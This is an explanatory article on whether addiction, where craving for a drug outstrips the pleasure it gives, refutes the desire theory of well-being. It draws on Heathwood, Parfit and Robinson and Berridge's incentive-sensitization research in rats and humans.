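# Addiction and the desire theory of well-being

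## What does the desire theory say, and why does addiction threaten it?

The desire theory of well-being is the view that what is good in itself for a person is getting what she wants, and that the stronger the desire, the more she benefits. Also called desire satisfactionism or preferentism, it is one of the leading accounts of what makes a life go well. Addiction is an awkward case for the theory because some people with addictions appear to crave a drug intensely while getting little or no pleasure from it. If the theory is true, each dose should still benefit them a great deal, which is hard to believe.

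Well-being, in the philosophical sense, is what is good in itself for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes it from other kinds of value. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for its recipients, but whether it was good for the giver remains an open question. Well-being is also different from its causes. Chris Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that clean water generally leaves people better off and house fires leave them worse off, but both do so by bringing about something else, which a theory of well-being is meant to identify.

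Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) sorts theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Desire theorists make up the third family, and they owe much of their standing to economics. Early welfare economists such as A.C. Pigou thought welfare consisted in states of mind, which Pigou proposed to measure indirectly, in money. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), later economists instead came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. On this view, a strong preference with no pleasure behind it counts as much as any other strong preference.

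### The theory in three theses

The simplest version of the desire theory consists of three theses, which Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, stated in order to defend them:

- Every satisfaction of an intrinsic desire is good in itself for the person, and every frustration of one is bad in itself for her.
- The amount of good equals the intensity of the desire, and the amount of bad equals the same intensity with a minus sign.
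- The value of a life, or of a stretch of a life, is the sum of all these goods and bads.

If s stands for the intensity of each satisfied desire and f for the intensity of each frustrated one, the well-being in a life is W = (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (f₁ + f₂ + …). Suppose that one morning a woman wants coffee with an intensity of 2 and gets it, wants to finish a crossword with an intensity of 3 and finishes it, and wants dry weather with an intensity of 4 and it rains. Her morning is worth 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. If she also craves a drug with an intensity of 9 and takes a dose that satisfies the craving, the total rises to 10, and most of it comes from the dose. The figures are invented, but the theses do imply that satisfying a stronger desire adds more well-being.

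An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means, such as wanting to turn on a CD player only in order to hear a band. If the desire theory counts only intrinsic desires, hearing the band is a benefit and turning on the player adds no further benefit. The restriction also explains why snow in the mountains does no good to a skier who wanted it only for a trip she then had to cancel. Heathwood notes that the restriction is more questionable than most writers assume. A father who hopes for straight As on his son's report card seems to gain something when they arrive, even if he wants the grades only as a means to something else.

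In the desire theory, a desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. In a case that Heathwood discusses, Parfit meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wants him to recover, and never learns that he did. An unrestricted desire theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which Parfit found implausible. One repair is to require that the person be aware of getting what she wants. Even then, the theory does not require pleasure, since a person can know that she got what she wanted and feel nothing about it.

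Desire theorists have a reason to leave feelings out of their account of well-being. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give a person any experiences she chose, such as those of writing a great novel. If she wanted to write a novel, the machine would not satisfy her desire, because she would only seem to write one. A desire theorist can therefore explain why plugging in looks like a bad choice, while a hedonist has more trouble doing so. But leaving feelings out also exposes the theory to the problem of addiction.

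Heathwood requires what he calls concurrence, meaning that the desire must still be present when its object arrives. Someone who wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, after losing interest, has not satisfied a desire in his sense. Only the desire's intensity during the satisfaction counts, however long or hard the person wanted the thing beforehand. A craving would thus add a lot to the total if it persisted while the person was taking the drug, but little if it vanished the moment the drug arrived.

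His version differs from some other desire theories in two further ways. First, it counts people's actual desires, whereas idealized versions count the desires a person would have under better conditions, usually full information. A typical example used to motivate idealizing is a person who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that she has developed an allergy to cherries. Second, his version is summative, meaning that it adds up particular satisfactions and frustrations. A global version counts only desires about a person's life, or a part of it, considered as a whole, and the best life is the one she most wants to lead. Summative and global versions can rank lives differently, because a person may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction of her desires.

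### Why people hold the theory

The main support for the desire theory is the idea that a person's good cannot be alien to her. Peter Railton (1986), in *Facts and Values*, held that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what she would find "compelling or attractive", at least if she were rational and aware. An account of her good that failed to engage her in this way would be "intolerably alienated". Philosophers call this requirement the resonance constraint. It explains why many people feel discomfort at being told that opera or mathematics would enrich their lives when neither interests them. Objective-list theorists, unlike desire theorists, have to explain that discomfort away.

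Willem van der Deijl (2022), in *Can desire-satisfaction alienate our good?*, doubts that the resonance constraint supports the desire theory. His example is Ben, a schoolboy who loves computer games and has no wish to study, go to college or lead an adult life. Ben knows that studying would give him more of what he will want later, so what is best for him, judged by desire satisfaction over a lifetime, doesn't appeal to him now. A desire theorist can answer that the goods of adult life will attract Ben when he gets them, and that the constraint should require no more than this. In van der Deijl's view, a constraint this weak permits a great deal of alienation at the time of choosing, and some hedonists can meet it too.

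Addiction raises a different difficulty from that dispute about timing. Railton claims that nothing is good for a person unless it engages her. The simple desire theory adds the converse, that whatever she intrinsically wants is good for her when she gets it. A craving for something worthless to her would be a counterexample only to the converse, so a critic can accept Railton's claim and still reject the theory. Railton's wording also pairs "compelling" with "attractive". The two usually go together, but a drug may be compelling to someone who does not find it attractive.

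### "Wanting" without "liking"

Some psychologists and neuroscientists describe this split with the terms "wanting" and "liking". "Wanting", in quotation marks, is a pull toward a reward that makes the reward or a reminder of it grab attention and prompts the person to seek it. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction when the reward arrives. "Wanting" is narrower than wanting in ordinary speech, which also covers considered wishes, so a person can "want" a cigarette while sincerely wanting to give up smoking.

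*Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophical draft, gives an everyday example. Its author breaks up days of writing with a few games of solitaire, decides that the current game will be the last, fails to win it, and starts another. The author still feels a pull to play, even though the game may have become boring by then. The author expects no enjoyment from another round, or even from winning it, and doesn't find the thought of going back to work unpleasant.

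The pull of an addiction can be far stronger than the urge to play one more game of solitaire. According to *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016), separable brain circuits produce "wanting" and "liking". Wanting depends on large systems involving the chemical messenger dopamine, and liking on smaller, more fragile systems. *Sensitization of Incentive Salience and the Transition to Addiction* (2020) reports that the desire for a drug can grow without withdrawal symptoms or any increase in pleasure. If that is right, the strength of a craving is a poor guide to how much the person will enjoy the drug.

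### The argument from craving

The threat to the desire theory takes the form of a short argument:

1. Some cravings are intense intrinsic desires.
2. If the desire theory is true, satisfying an intrinsic desire is good in itself for the person in proportion to the intensity of the desire.
3. Satisfying some of these intense cravings does the person little or no good in itself.
4. Therefore, the desire theory is false.

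The least disputable part of the argument against the desire theory is that cravings can be intense. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2014), the philosopher Richard Holton and the psychologist Kent Berridge open with a drinker, apparently quoted by William James, who said he could not keep from walking in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. They take him to voice one side of a polarized debate, which holds that addicts act from an irresistible compulsion. The argument against the desire theory does not depend on that side being right, because it needs only strong desires, which a person may resist.

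Whether cravings are intrinsic is less clear. Someone who takes a drug only to quiet the urge for it wants the drug as a means, so the simple theory assigns no value to the dose itself. But *Liking versus Wanting* suggests that people can also pursue a drug without any further end in view, and without expecting to like it. Each description may fit different people, or the same person on different days. The argument requires only that some cravings are intrinsic.

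Premise 2 combines Heathwood's theses about value and intensity, so a desire theorist can deny it only by changing the theory. One change is to exclude cravings. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. If only genuine attraction bears on well-being, a mere disposition to seek a drug is not a relevant desire, however strong it is.

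The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is a weaker claim than it may look. The general objection that Heathwood answered in 2005 concerned desires whose satisfaction does not make a person better off at all. Here the theory is in trouble even if satisfying the desire brings a small benefit. Suppose the dose brings a faint pleasure that is worth something. The simple theory implies that the benefit is proportional to the strength of the craving, so it would still exaggerate the dose's value.

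### Three claims to keep apart

Not all intuitions about addiction bear on this argument, because people easily confuse three claims. The most relevant is that satisfying a craving on a particular occasion is not good in itself for the person. Assessing this claim requires comparing two lives that are exactly alike except that the person satisfies the craving in only one of them. The comparison excludes later illness and debt, as well as any relief from an unpleasant urge. It is hard to imagine because real doses have such effects, good and bad. If the life with the satisfied craving is no better, the simple desire theory is false.

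The claim that addiction makes a life worse overall is much less controversial, and a desire theorist can accept it. Addiction can deprive a person of her health, her work and her friends, all of which she may also want. In the arithmetic used earlier, a dose worth 9 that leads to frustrations worth 30 leaves her 21 worse off. So a life ruined by addiction is not a counterexample to the theory, provided the frustrations outweigh the satisfactions.

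A further claim is that giving someone a craving she can always satisfy does not improve her life. Parfit's addiction case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, supports this claim with a drug that is free, always available and never enjoyable. A person could accept the claim and still think that satisfying an existing craving is good in itself. She might compare a craving to a debt, since paying off a debt is a gain for someone who already owes the money, but nobody gains from receiving a new debt together with the exact sum needed to pay it. The summative theory is incompatible with this comparison, because a new desire of intensity 9, promptly satisfied, adds 9 to the total, and another 9 every morning the craving returns. A global theorist can avoid that result if the person with the craving would prefer, looking at her life as a whole, never to have had it.

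## How can a craving grow while the pleasure does not?

The argument from craving depends on cases in which the craving for a drug is out of proportion to any good in taking it. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation of how such cases could arise, the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction, in *The neural basis of drug craving* (1993). In their view, repeated drug use can enlarge the brain's "wanting" response to a drug and its cues for years, with no matching increase in "liking". Much of the direct evidence for the mechanism comes from rats, since experimenters can alter a rat's brain and then measure "wanting" and "liking" separately.

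### From cue to craving

For much of the twentieth century, the most widely accepted explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, list several facts that this explanation leaves out. People become addicted to cocaine although it causes only weak withdrawal, and they often take nicotine although it is not strongly pleasurable. Many also relapse months or years after a detoxification program, when withdrawal is long over.

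Research in the 1980s pointed to a different explanation. Repeated use of a drug weakens some of its effects, which is called tolerance, but strengthens others, which is called sensitization. Rats that repeatedly receive amphetamine or cocaine run about more in response to the drug, and their brains release more dopamine. The dominant theory at the time was that dopamine produces pleasure. On that theory, sensitization should have let people with addictions enjoy a drug more and make do with less of it, but this is not what happens in addiction. If dopamine produces "wanting" instead, sensitization could make people crave a drug more without making them enjoy it more.

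A man who regularly smokes cocaine from the same glass pipe learns to expect the drug when he sees the pipe. The sight of it then sets off a burst of activity in his mesolimbic system, a set of dopamine neurons that run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and other regions deep in the forebrain. The burst makes both the pipe and the cocaine attractive, so they hold his attention and draw him toward them. If he is susceptible, further use makes the system more reactive, and the pipe sets off a larger burst. The change persists after he stops smoking. A year later he may come across a pipe, feel no withdrawal, expect little enjoyment, and still have a strong urge to smoke.

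A sensitized system overreacts only at particular moments, when the person meets a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, and stress can make the reaction stronger. Craving also depends on the setting. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over.

Animals differ greatly in how readily they become sensitized, depending on their genes, sex, hormones and past stress. The pattern of use also matters. Rats that take cocaine in short binges separated by pauses show more addiction-like behavior than rats with continuous access for six hours or more a day. According to figures that Robinson and Berridge cite, only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted. They accept that many people use drugs for other reasons, such as fitting in or relieving distress, and never become sensitized.

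Sensitization can be hard to detect at first. Some critics argued that rats that had taken very large amounts of cocaine did not show it, which would have been a serious problem for the theory. Later experiments found it in such rats 30 days after their last cocaine. Tolerance and withdrawal had apparently masked it until then.

It is less clear how many drugs the mechanism covers. Most of the original evidence came from stimulants such as amphetamine and cocaine, and some researchers doubt that opioid use depends on dopamine in the same way. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that the mechanism applies to opioids too, but they acknowledge that human studies of opioids and dopamine release are scarce and somewhat contradictory.

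### Measuring "liking" in a rat

A rat cannot rate its pleasure, so researchers watch how it reacts to tastes. Sweet tastes make human infants lick their lips and bitter tastes make them gape, and apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. In a taste reactivity test, an experimenter infuses a solution into the rat's mouth through a small tube, films the rat, and counts its reactions in slow-motion playback. Rhythmic tongue movements and paw licking count as "liking", while gapes and head shakes count as disgust. Because the solution goes straight into the mouth, the test can measure "liking" even in a rat that would make no effort to get the solution.

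Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in part of rats' brains. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet even those that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and a neighboring region had normal "liking" reactions to a sweet solution. They could also learn to dislike one sweet taste, and a drug that does not act on dopamine increased their "liking" reactions to another. Dopamine therefore seems necessary for pursuing a sweet reward but not for enjoying it.

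The smaller systems behind "liking" include sites that respond to opioids and to the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge describe one of these sites, a "hotspot" of about a cubic millimeter in the nucleus accumbens. Injecting anandamide, one of the cannabis-like chemicals, into the hotspot more than doubled rats' "liking" reactions to sugar. The researchers also compare the effects of opioids inside and outside the hotspot, and conclude that the opioid sites responsible for "liking" are separable from those that influence "wanting".

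However, facial reactions are only indirect evidence of felt pleasure. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* points out that some animals and infants without a working forebrain still make the faces typical of sweet tastes. The review takes this to mean that other parts of the brain contribute to "liking". A skeptic could reply that the faces may occur without any experience of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge themselves use "liking", in quotation marks, for an objective reaction that may or may not be conscious, and liking, without quotation marks, for the experience of pleasure. The argument from craving is partly about felt pleasure, so it needs evidence from people as well as the facial reactions of rats.

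### Measuring "wanting"

"Wanting" is visible in what an animal does before it gets the reward. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* gives three signs that a cue has acquired incentive salience. Animals approach the cue, work to get the cue by itself, and work harder for the reward when the cue appears.

Researchers test whether a cue increases effort with a procedure called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. A rat first learns to press a lever for sugar. In separate sessions, when it cannot press the lever, it learns that a light comes before free sugar. The experimenter then turns on the light while the rat can press the lever, but neither the light nor the presses are followed by sugar. If the rat presses more during the light, the taste of sugar cannot be encouraging it, because it gets none. The extra presses also cannot be a habit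 of pressing when the light comes on, because the rat has never pressed the lever during the light before.

### More work for sugar without more "liking"

Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, used this procedure to test the effects of extra dopamine activity. Thirty rats spent 14 days learning to press one of two levers for sugar pellets. Ten then saw a 30-second light 50 times, each time just before three free pellets arrived. For another ten, the light and the pellets came at unrelated times, so the light did not predict the pellets. The last ten learned to associate sugar with a sound. Before the tests, they injected the nucleus accumbens with either amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity, or an inactive fluid. They later excluded the rats whose injections had missed the target, leaving eight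 in each group.

In rats for which the light predicted sugar, amphetamine increased pressing on the sugar lever by up to 400 percent while the light was on, and higher doses had larger effects. It did not increase pressing on the other lever during the light. When the light went off, the rats returned to pressing the sugar lever at about their ordinary rate. If amphetamine had made the rats restless, or had led them to expect more sugar in general, they should also have pressed the sugar lever much more when the light was off.

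The rats were probably not just rushing toward the light, which was built into the lever. In the group that had learned about the sound, the sound more than doubled the rate of pressing for sugar under amphetamine, even though it came from a speaker on the wall, well away from the lever.

Wyvell and Berridge then gave the same doses to other rats and recorded their taste reactions. They used a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine so that they could see a change in either direction. In the 11 rats whose injections reached the target, amphetamine did not increase "liking" at any dose. If anything, the reactions became slightly less positive. The group was too small to rule out a tiny increase, but morphine injected at a similar site does increase "liking" of sugar, so the test can detect an increase.

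A chemical that the brain releases under stress has a similar effect on effort to amphetamine. *Nucleus accumbens corticotropin-releasing factor increases cue-triggered motivation for sucrose reward* reports that it increased pressing for sugar during the cue but not at other times. Stress might therefore intensify a craving directly, even in someone who is not taking the drug to feel less stressed.

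The reward in these experiments was sugar, which rats enjoy. The results show that "wanting" can increase without any increase in "liking", but not that it can occur without "liking". They also do not show whether dopamine creates a new pull toward sugar or amplifies the memory of how good sugar was.

### A craving with no pleasant memory behind it

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports behavior in rats that memories of pleasure cannot explain. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson.) Each time a metal lever briefly entered their cage, the rats then got an unpleasant taste of water about as salty as the Dead Sea, and they learned to find the lever repulsive. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives and brought the lever back. At the first encounter, the rats jumped on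 the lever and gnawed it, although they had not tasted the salt again and had only ever found it disgusting.

Sodium depletion had made the rats' mesolimbic systems more reactive. Mike Robinson and Berridge found raised levels of Fos, a marker of recent neural activity, in the nucleus accumbens and several connected regions. The rats' behavior is strong evidence that a craving does not have to come from accumulated pleasant experiences.

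The salt experiment is weaker evidence for "wanting" without "liking", because rats that lack salt also come to enjoy intensely salty tastes. The rats would probably have enjoyed the salt they were pursuing if they had got it. A person in their position would not be a counterexample to the desire theory, since getting the salt would both satisfy a desire and bring pleasure.

### Rats that seek out a shock

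Warlow and colleagues (2020) came closer to the case that a critic of the desire theory needs. They stimulated a rat's amygdala, a region that can activate the mesolimbic system, during the rat's brief encounters with a metal rod that gave it mildly painful shocks. They did this with optogenetics, which uses light to switch on selected neurons.

A normal rat touches the rod once or twice, then avoids it and reacts to it defensively. According to Robinson and Berridge, the stimulated rats soon came back, hovered over the rod and touched it repeatedly despite the shocks. They climbed over a barrier to reach it and sought out cues associated with the shocks. When the same stimulation accompanied sugar, rats pursued only sugar and ignored cocaine. When it accompanied cocaine, they did the reverse.

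Robinson and Berridge report that the stimulation does not enhance "liking" and that the shocks remained unpleasant. If so, the rats that returned to the rod "wanted" something that gave them only pain, unlike someone who puts up with an injection because the drug feels good.

Robinson and Berridge regard this "wanting what hurts" as proof of principle. Stimulation with light in a laboratory differs from a history of drug use, and they suggest only that a few extreme human addictions may involve "wanting" a target the person does not like. Even that modest claim matters to the philosophical argument, because something like the craving Parfit imagined, for a drug that never gives pleasure, appears to be possible in a mammal's brain.

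### A formula for the pull

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, expressed the difference between learning and "wanting" mathematically. They began with a standard model in which an animal stores a value for each cue. The stored value, V, is the total reward that the animal expects to follow, with later rewards counting for less:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

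Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In the standard model, the animal changes V only gradually, when rewards turn out better or worse than it expected. A cue for disgusting salt should therefore stay repulsive until the animal has tasted the salt again and found it pleasant, but for the sodium-depleted rats the cue stopped being repulsive before they had tasted the salt again.

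Zhang and colleagues therefore added a factor, κ (kappa), for the current state of the animal's body and brain. In the simplest version of their model, the pull of a cue is its learned value multiplied by kappa:

pull = κ × V

When kappa is 1, the pull equals the learned value. Hunger, amphetamine or sensitization can raise kappa above 1, and eating one's fill can lower it below 1. Suppose a cue has a learned value of 2. If kappa rises from 1 to 5, the pull rises from 2 to 10, even though the animal has learned nothing new and the reward need not be any more pleasant than before. A person in this state could correctly expect only modest pleasure from a drug and still feel an intense urge to take it.

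Each kind of reward has its own kappa. Hunger mostly increases the pull of food cues, and addiction mostly increases the pull of drug cues, although Zhang and colleagues allow for some spillover. Because kappa multiplies the learned value of a cue that is present, the pull can vanish when the cue does, even if kappa stays high.

But multiplication cannot explain the salt experiments. If the learned value is −1.3 and kappa is 5, the product is −6.5, which would make the cue even more repulsive. For cases where an unpleasant thing becomes attractive, Zhang and colleagues instead add the logarithm of kappa to the learned value. With a natural logarithm, the pull is −1.3 + 1.6, or about 0.3, and the animal approaches. They rejected the simpler option of making kappa negative because this would reverse the order of a series of rewards, so the most unpleasant of several salt solutions would become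 the most attractive.

Having two formulas makes the model more flexible but also harder to refute, because a researcher has to judge which one fits the situation. Zhang and colleagues present their model as a step toward a better one.

They also tested a more specific prediction. In the full model, kappa magnifies only the reward that comes immediately after a cue. Suppose an early cue is followed by a late cue and then by sugar worth 2, and γ is 0.5. The early cue has a pull of 0.5 × 2 = 1, whatever kappa is. The late cue has a pull of 2 when kappa is 1, and of 10 when kappa is 5. Extra dopamine activity should therefore make the late cue much more attractive and leave the early one unchanged.

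Berridge and his colleagues taught rats that an early cue and then a late cue came before sugar, and gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine. A month later, they recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. In normal rats, the neurons responded most to the early cue, which gave the most information about what was coming. In rats sensitized by the repeated doses, and in rats that had just received amphetamine, the response shifted toward the late cue. The shift was largest in sensitized rats given a fresh dose, and it was present the first time the rats met the cue in their new state. The neurons' response to the sugar itself did not change.

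As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the interpretation assumes that the early cue best predicts sugar while the late cue is more strongly "wanted". The rats' behavior supports the assumption, since they poked their noses into the sugar dish far more often during the late cue.

The timing of the pull also matters to the desire theory because of Heathwood's concurrence requirement. The sugar experiments do not show how long a surge of "wanting" lasts in someone taking a drug. But a drug that increases dopamine activity, such as amphetamine, could keep kappa high while the person takes it.

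### What happens to "liking"

The incentive-sensitization theory does not require drugs to become less enjoyable, although people often think it does. Robinson and Berridge accept part of the blame for this misunderstanding, because a figure in their 1993 article showed the liking of drugs declining moderately as "wanting" grew. They drew it that way to accommodate the popular explanation that people increase their doses because each dose gives them less pleasure than before. People may increase their doses for other reasons, such as becoming tolerant of a drug's unpleasant or disabling effects, which lets them take more of it.

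The theory requires only that "wanting" grow out of proportion to "liking". Robinson and Berridge suspect that some people with addictions enjoy their drugs as much as ever, that others enjoy them slightly less, and that a few get no significant pleasure from them. Even a person whose pleasure is stable is a problem for the simple desire theory. If "wanting" is the kind of desire that counts toward well-being, and it stays strong while he takes the drug, then the simple desire theory implies that an increase in kappa from 1 to 5 makes the same dose five times as good for him, although he enjoys it no more than before.

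## Do people with addictions want what they do not enjoy?

People, unlike rats, can report how much they want a drug and how much they enjoy it. Their reports mostly suggest that they come to want the drug more than they enjoy it, and much less often that they want it without enjoying it at all. Researchers also disagree about why people with addictions keep taking drugs, and if some of their explanations are right, addiction would not be a counterexample to the desire theory.

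### Working for a dose that nobody noticed

In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991) studied five volunteers who had injected heroin in the past. Each weekday, a volunteer could earn one injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. The injection contained a placebo or one of several doses of morphine, and each dose was available for a week.

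The volunteers did not keep working for the placebo. Four of the five did work for the lowest dose of morphine, 3.75 milligrams, although they reported no effects different from the placebo's. All five worked for the higher doses. They reported liking the drug at the highest dose, 30 milligrams, but the doses in between had inconsistent effects. The lever and the lights were the same in the placebo weeks, so the routine alone cannot explain why people worked for the lowest dose.

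Marian Fischman observed something similar with cocaine users, according to Robinson and Berridge. On one day of her experiment, the users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and gave only salt water, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They often insisted they had tried the two buttons equally.

Robinson and Berridge take these results as evidence that "wanting" can occur without either conscious pleasure or conscious desire. This makes the volunteers awkward examples for a critic of the desire theory, because the critic needs a case of intense craving. A desire theorist can reply that the volunteers had no desire of the kind that matters for well-being, or that they had only a weak one, which benefited them only a little. The 3,000 presses count against the claim that the desire was weak.

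### Dopamine in people

If dopamine produces "wanting" in people, as it seems to in rats, then lowering it should weaken craving without reducing pleasure. Marco Leyton and colleagues (2005) tested this in a preliminary study of cocaine by reducing the supply of substances the body uses to make dopamine. This reduced craving but not euphoria. Robinson and Berridge also cite studies of people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine. Even patients who had become apathetic about food and other rewards gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

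To test for sensitization, Isabelle Boileau and colleagues (2006) gave healthy men several doses of amphetamine. Using brain scans, they found that the drug came to release more dopamine than it had at first. Robinson and Berridge cite this study when they claim that sensitization can last for years in people. But the men did not have addictions, so the study shows only that the human brain can become sensitized, not that this happens in addiction.

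Brain scans of people with addictions have given less consistent results. In 1997 Nora Volkow and colleagues gave a stimulant to detoxified cocaine users and found that it released less dopamine in their brains than in other people's. If cocaine had sensitized their dopamine systems, it should have released more.

Robinson and Berridge reply that sensitization often shows only in a setting that the person associates with the drug. A hospital scanner is not such a setting, and may even signal that no cocaine is coming. They cite one study that found a sensitized dopamine response in cocaine users who prepared the drug with their usual equipment, and another that found no such response without the equipment. This reply is plausible, but it depends on comparing separate studies. Scanning the same cocaine users with and without their equipment would be a better test.

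Volkow's interpretation of the blunted response would not help the desire theory either. In a 2016 article that Robinson and Berridge quote, she and her colleagues wrote that weaker dopamine release leaves people with addictions less euphoric after a dose than when they first started using the drug. Robinson and Berridge object that this treats dopamine as the source of pleasure. But both sides think that people can go on seeking a drug out of proportion to their enjoyment of it. They disagree about whether this happens because people want the drug more or because they enjoy it less.

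### Parkinson's patients who develop new urges

The treatment of Parkinson's disease has unintentionally provided something close to an experiment on dopamine and wanting. Patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or have behavioral addictions, such as compulsive gambling. But some medications stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 percent of patients who take them may experience strong new urges. These sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex.

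Other patients crave the medication itself. They take far more than the prescribed amount of L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and some visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. They do not necessarily like L-dopa more than other patients do. In a brain-scanning study of such patients, those who released more dopamine after taking L-dopa reported more compulsive wanting, but not more liking.

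Later studies found that these patients could still crave L-dopa just after a dose, sometimes even more strongly than before, although researchers had first assumed that they craved it only when it had worn off. A craving that persists after the patient has swallowed the drug seems to meet Heathwood's concurrence requirement, although by then some of the craving may be for the next dose.

The gambling cases are harder to interpret. If a man's urge to gamble starts when he begins taking a prescribed drug and stops when he comes off it, the drug probably caused the urge, but he may still enjoy gambling. If he enjoys it as much as he wants it, he is not a counterexample to the desire theory.

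### Asking drinkers what they want and what they like

King, Vena and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder*, followed 190 drinkers for ten years. At the start, the participants were between 21 and 35 and none had ever been dependent on alcohol. Each had alcohol in one laboratory session and a placebo in another. The researchers told them only that the drink might contain alcohol, a stimulant, a sedative, a placebo or some combination. Over the three hours after drinking, the participants repeatedly rated how much they liked the effect and how much they would like more of the drink. Most repeated the sessions five and ten years later.

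By the tenth year, 39 participants had an alcohol use disorder, the current medical term for problem drinking that ranges from mild to severe. According to the summary of the results that Robinson and Berridge quote, these people's wanting increased over the decade while their liking "remained high and stable". Participants who had reported the most stimulation, liking and wanting in the first session were the most likely to develop the disorder.

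If a woman rates her wanting at 80 out of 100 and her liking at 60, she does not necessarily want alcohol more than she likes it, because the two scales may not be comparable. The change over ten years is more informative than a single pair of ratings, since each rating can be compared with earlier ratings on the same scale. The timing of the questions also helps the critic of the desire theory, because participants still wanted more alcohol when they were already feeling its effects.

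However, 20 of the 39 had only a mild disorder, and people with severe addictions might enjoy alcohol less. *Haven't lost the positive feeling* (2022), a later study from the same project, tested 60 drinkers, all of whom already had the disorder, in three sessions each. The researchers concluded that such drinkers can still get pleasure from alcohol, even at a stage when they have no significant withdrawal symptoms.

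People who are dependent on alcohol may still get pleasure from it, even if that pleasure doesn't drive their craving. Bujarski and colleagues (2017) gave alcohol to several groups of drinkers and found that feelings of stimulation came before craving in heavy drinkers who were not dependent on alcohol, but not in those who were. Yet the dependent drinkers reported more stimulation than the heavy drinkers. Apparently, the alcohol stimulated them and they craved more of it, but the stimulation did not lead to the craving.

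*Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* reports a result similar to that of the ten-year study of drinkers. People with compulsive sexual behavior reported more wanting, but no more liking, in response to sexual material than a comparison group did. More explicit material increased wanting and liking in both groups.

Heroin can also remain pleasurable. *Investigating expectation and reward in human opioid addiction with [11C]raclopride PET* describes ten people with opioid addictions who received heroin during a brain scan. Their ratings of feeling high rose by about 52 points on average, although individuals differed a lot. In a scan with no drug, they all gave ratings of zero. But the 20 current and former heroin users interviewed for *Changes in the development of opioid tolerance on re-exposure* said the drug's effect faded with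 regular use, and their most common response was to take more. A person may therefore get less pleasure from the same dose than she used to, but about as much from the larger dose she now takes.

### Relief, habit and weak restraint

Persistent drug use does not by itself prove that someone has an intense craving. *Craving for drugs*, by the philosopher Hanna Pickard (2024), discusses early experiments in which rats with unlimited access to cocaine pressed a lever for it repeatedly while neglecting food and water, and 90 percent died within three weeks. Pickard argues that before concluding that the rats had an overwhelming desire for cocaine, one has to show that desire, and not something else, explains what they did.

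Another possible explanation is that people with addictions take drugs to relieve withdrawal or other distress. The neuroscientist George Koob and his colleagues think that repeated use strengthens an unpleasant reaction to the drug, and that people keep using it mainly to escape that reaction. If they are right, the typical dose is not a counterexample to the desire theory. Someone who takes heroin to end severe withdrawal wants it only as a means to relief, which is a real benefit.

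Martinez, Brandt and colleagues point out in *The subjective experience of heroin effects among individuals with chronic opioid use* that, on this view, long-term users should mostly say they take opioids to avoid feeling bad. *Consumer expectations, drug effects, price and purity of heroin and cocaine* provides some evidence against this from drug consumption rooms, where people can use drugs under supervision. Of 59 heroin users who wrote down what effect they expected, 26 expected relaxation, 15 intoxication and only nine relief from withdrawal. But fewer than one in five of the study's heroin users answered the question, and some who expected to feel "calm" may have meant relief.

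Habit would remove the counterexample in a different way. In psychologists' strict sense, a habit is a response that a stimulus triggers directly, without any desire for the outcome. To test for one, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with nausea. They then return the rat to the lever but give it no food, so that only past learning can guide it. A rat with little training presses less than before, but a rat with a lot of training presses just as much. If a man lights cigarettes purely out of habit in this sense, he has no desire for them, so according to the desire theory, smoking them does not benefit him.

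Robinson and Berridge retell an example from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie. He was explaining to a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Guthrie had always lit a cigarette after eating, and had done so again without noticing.

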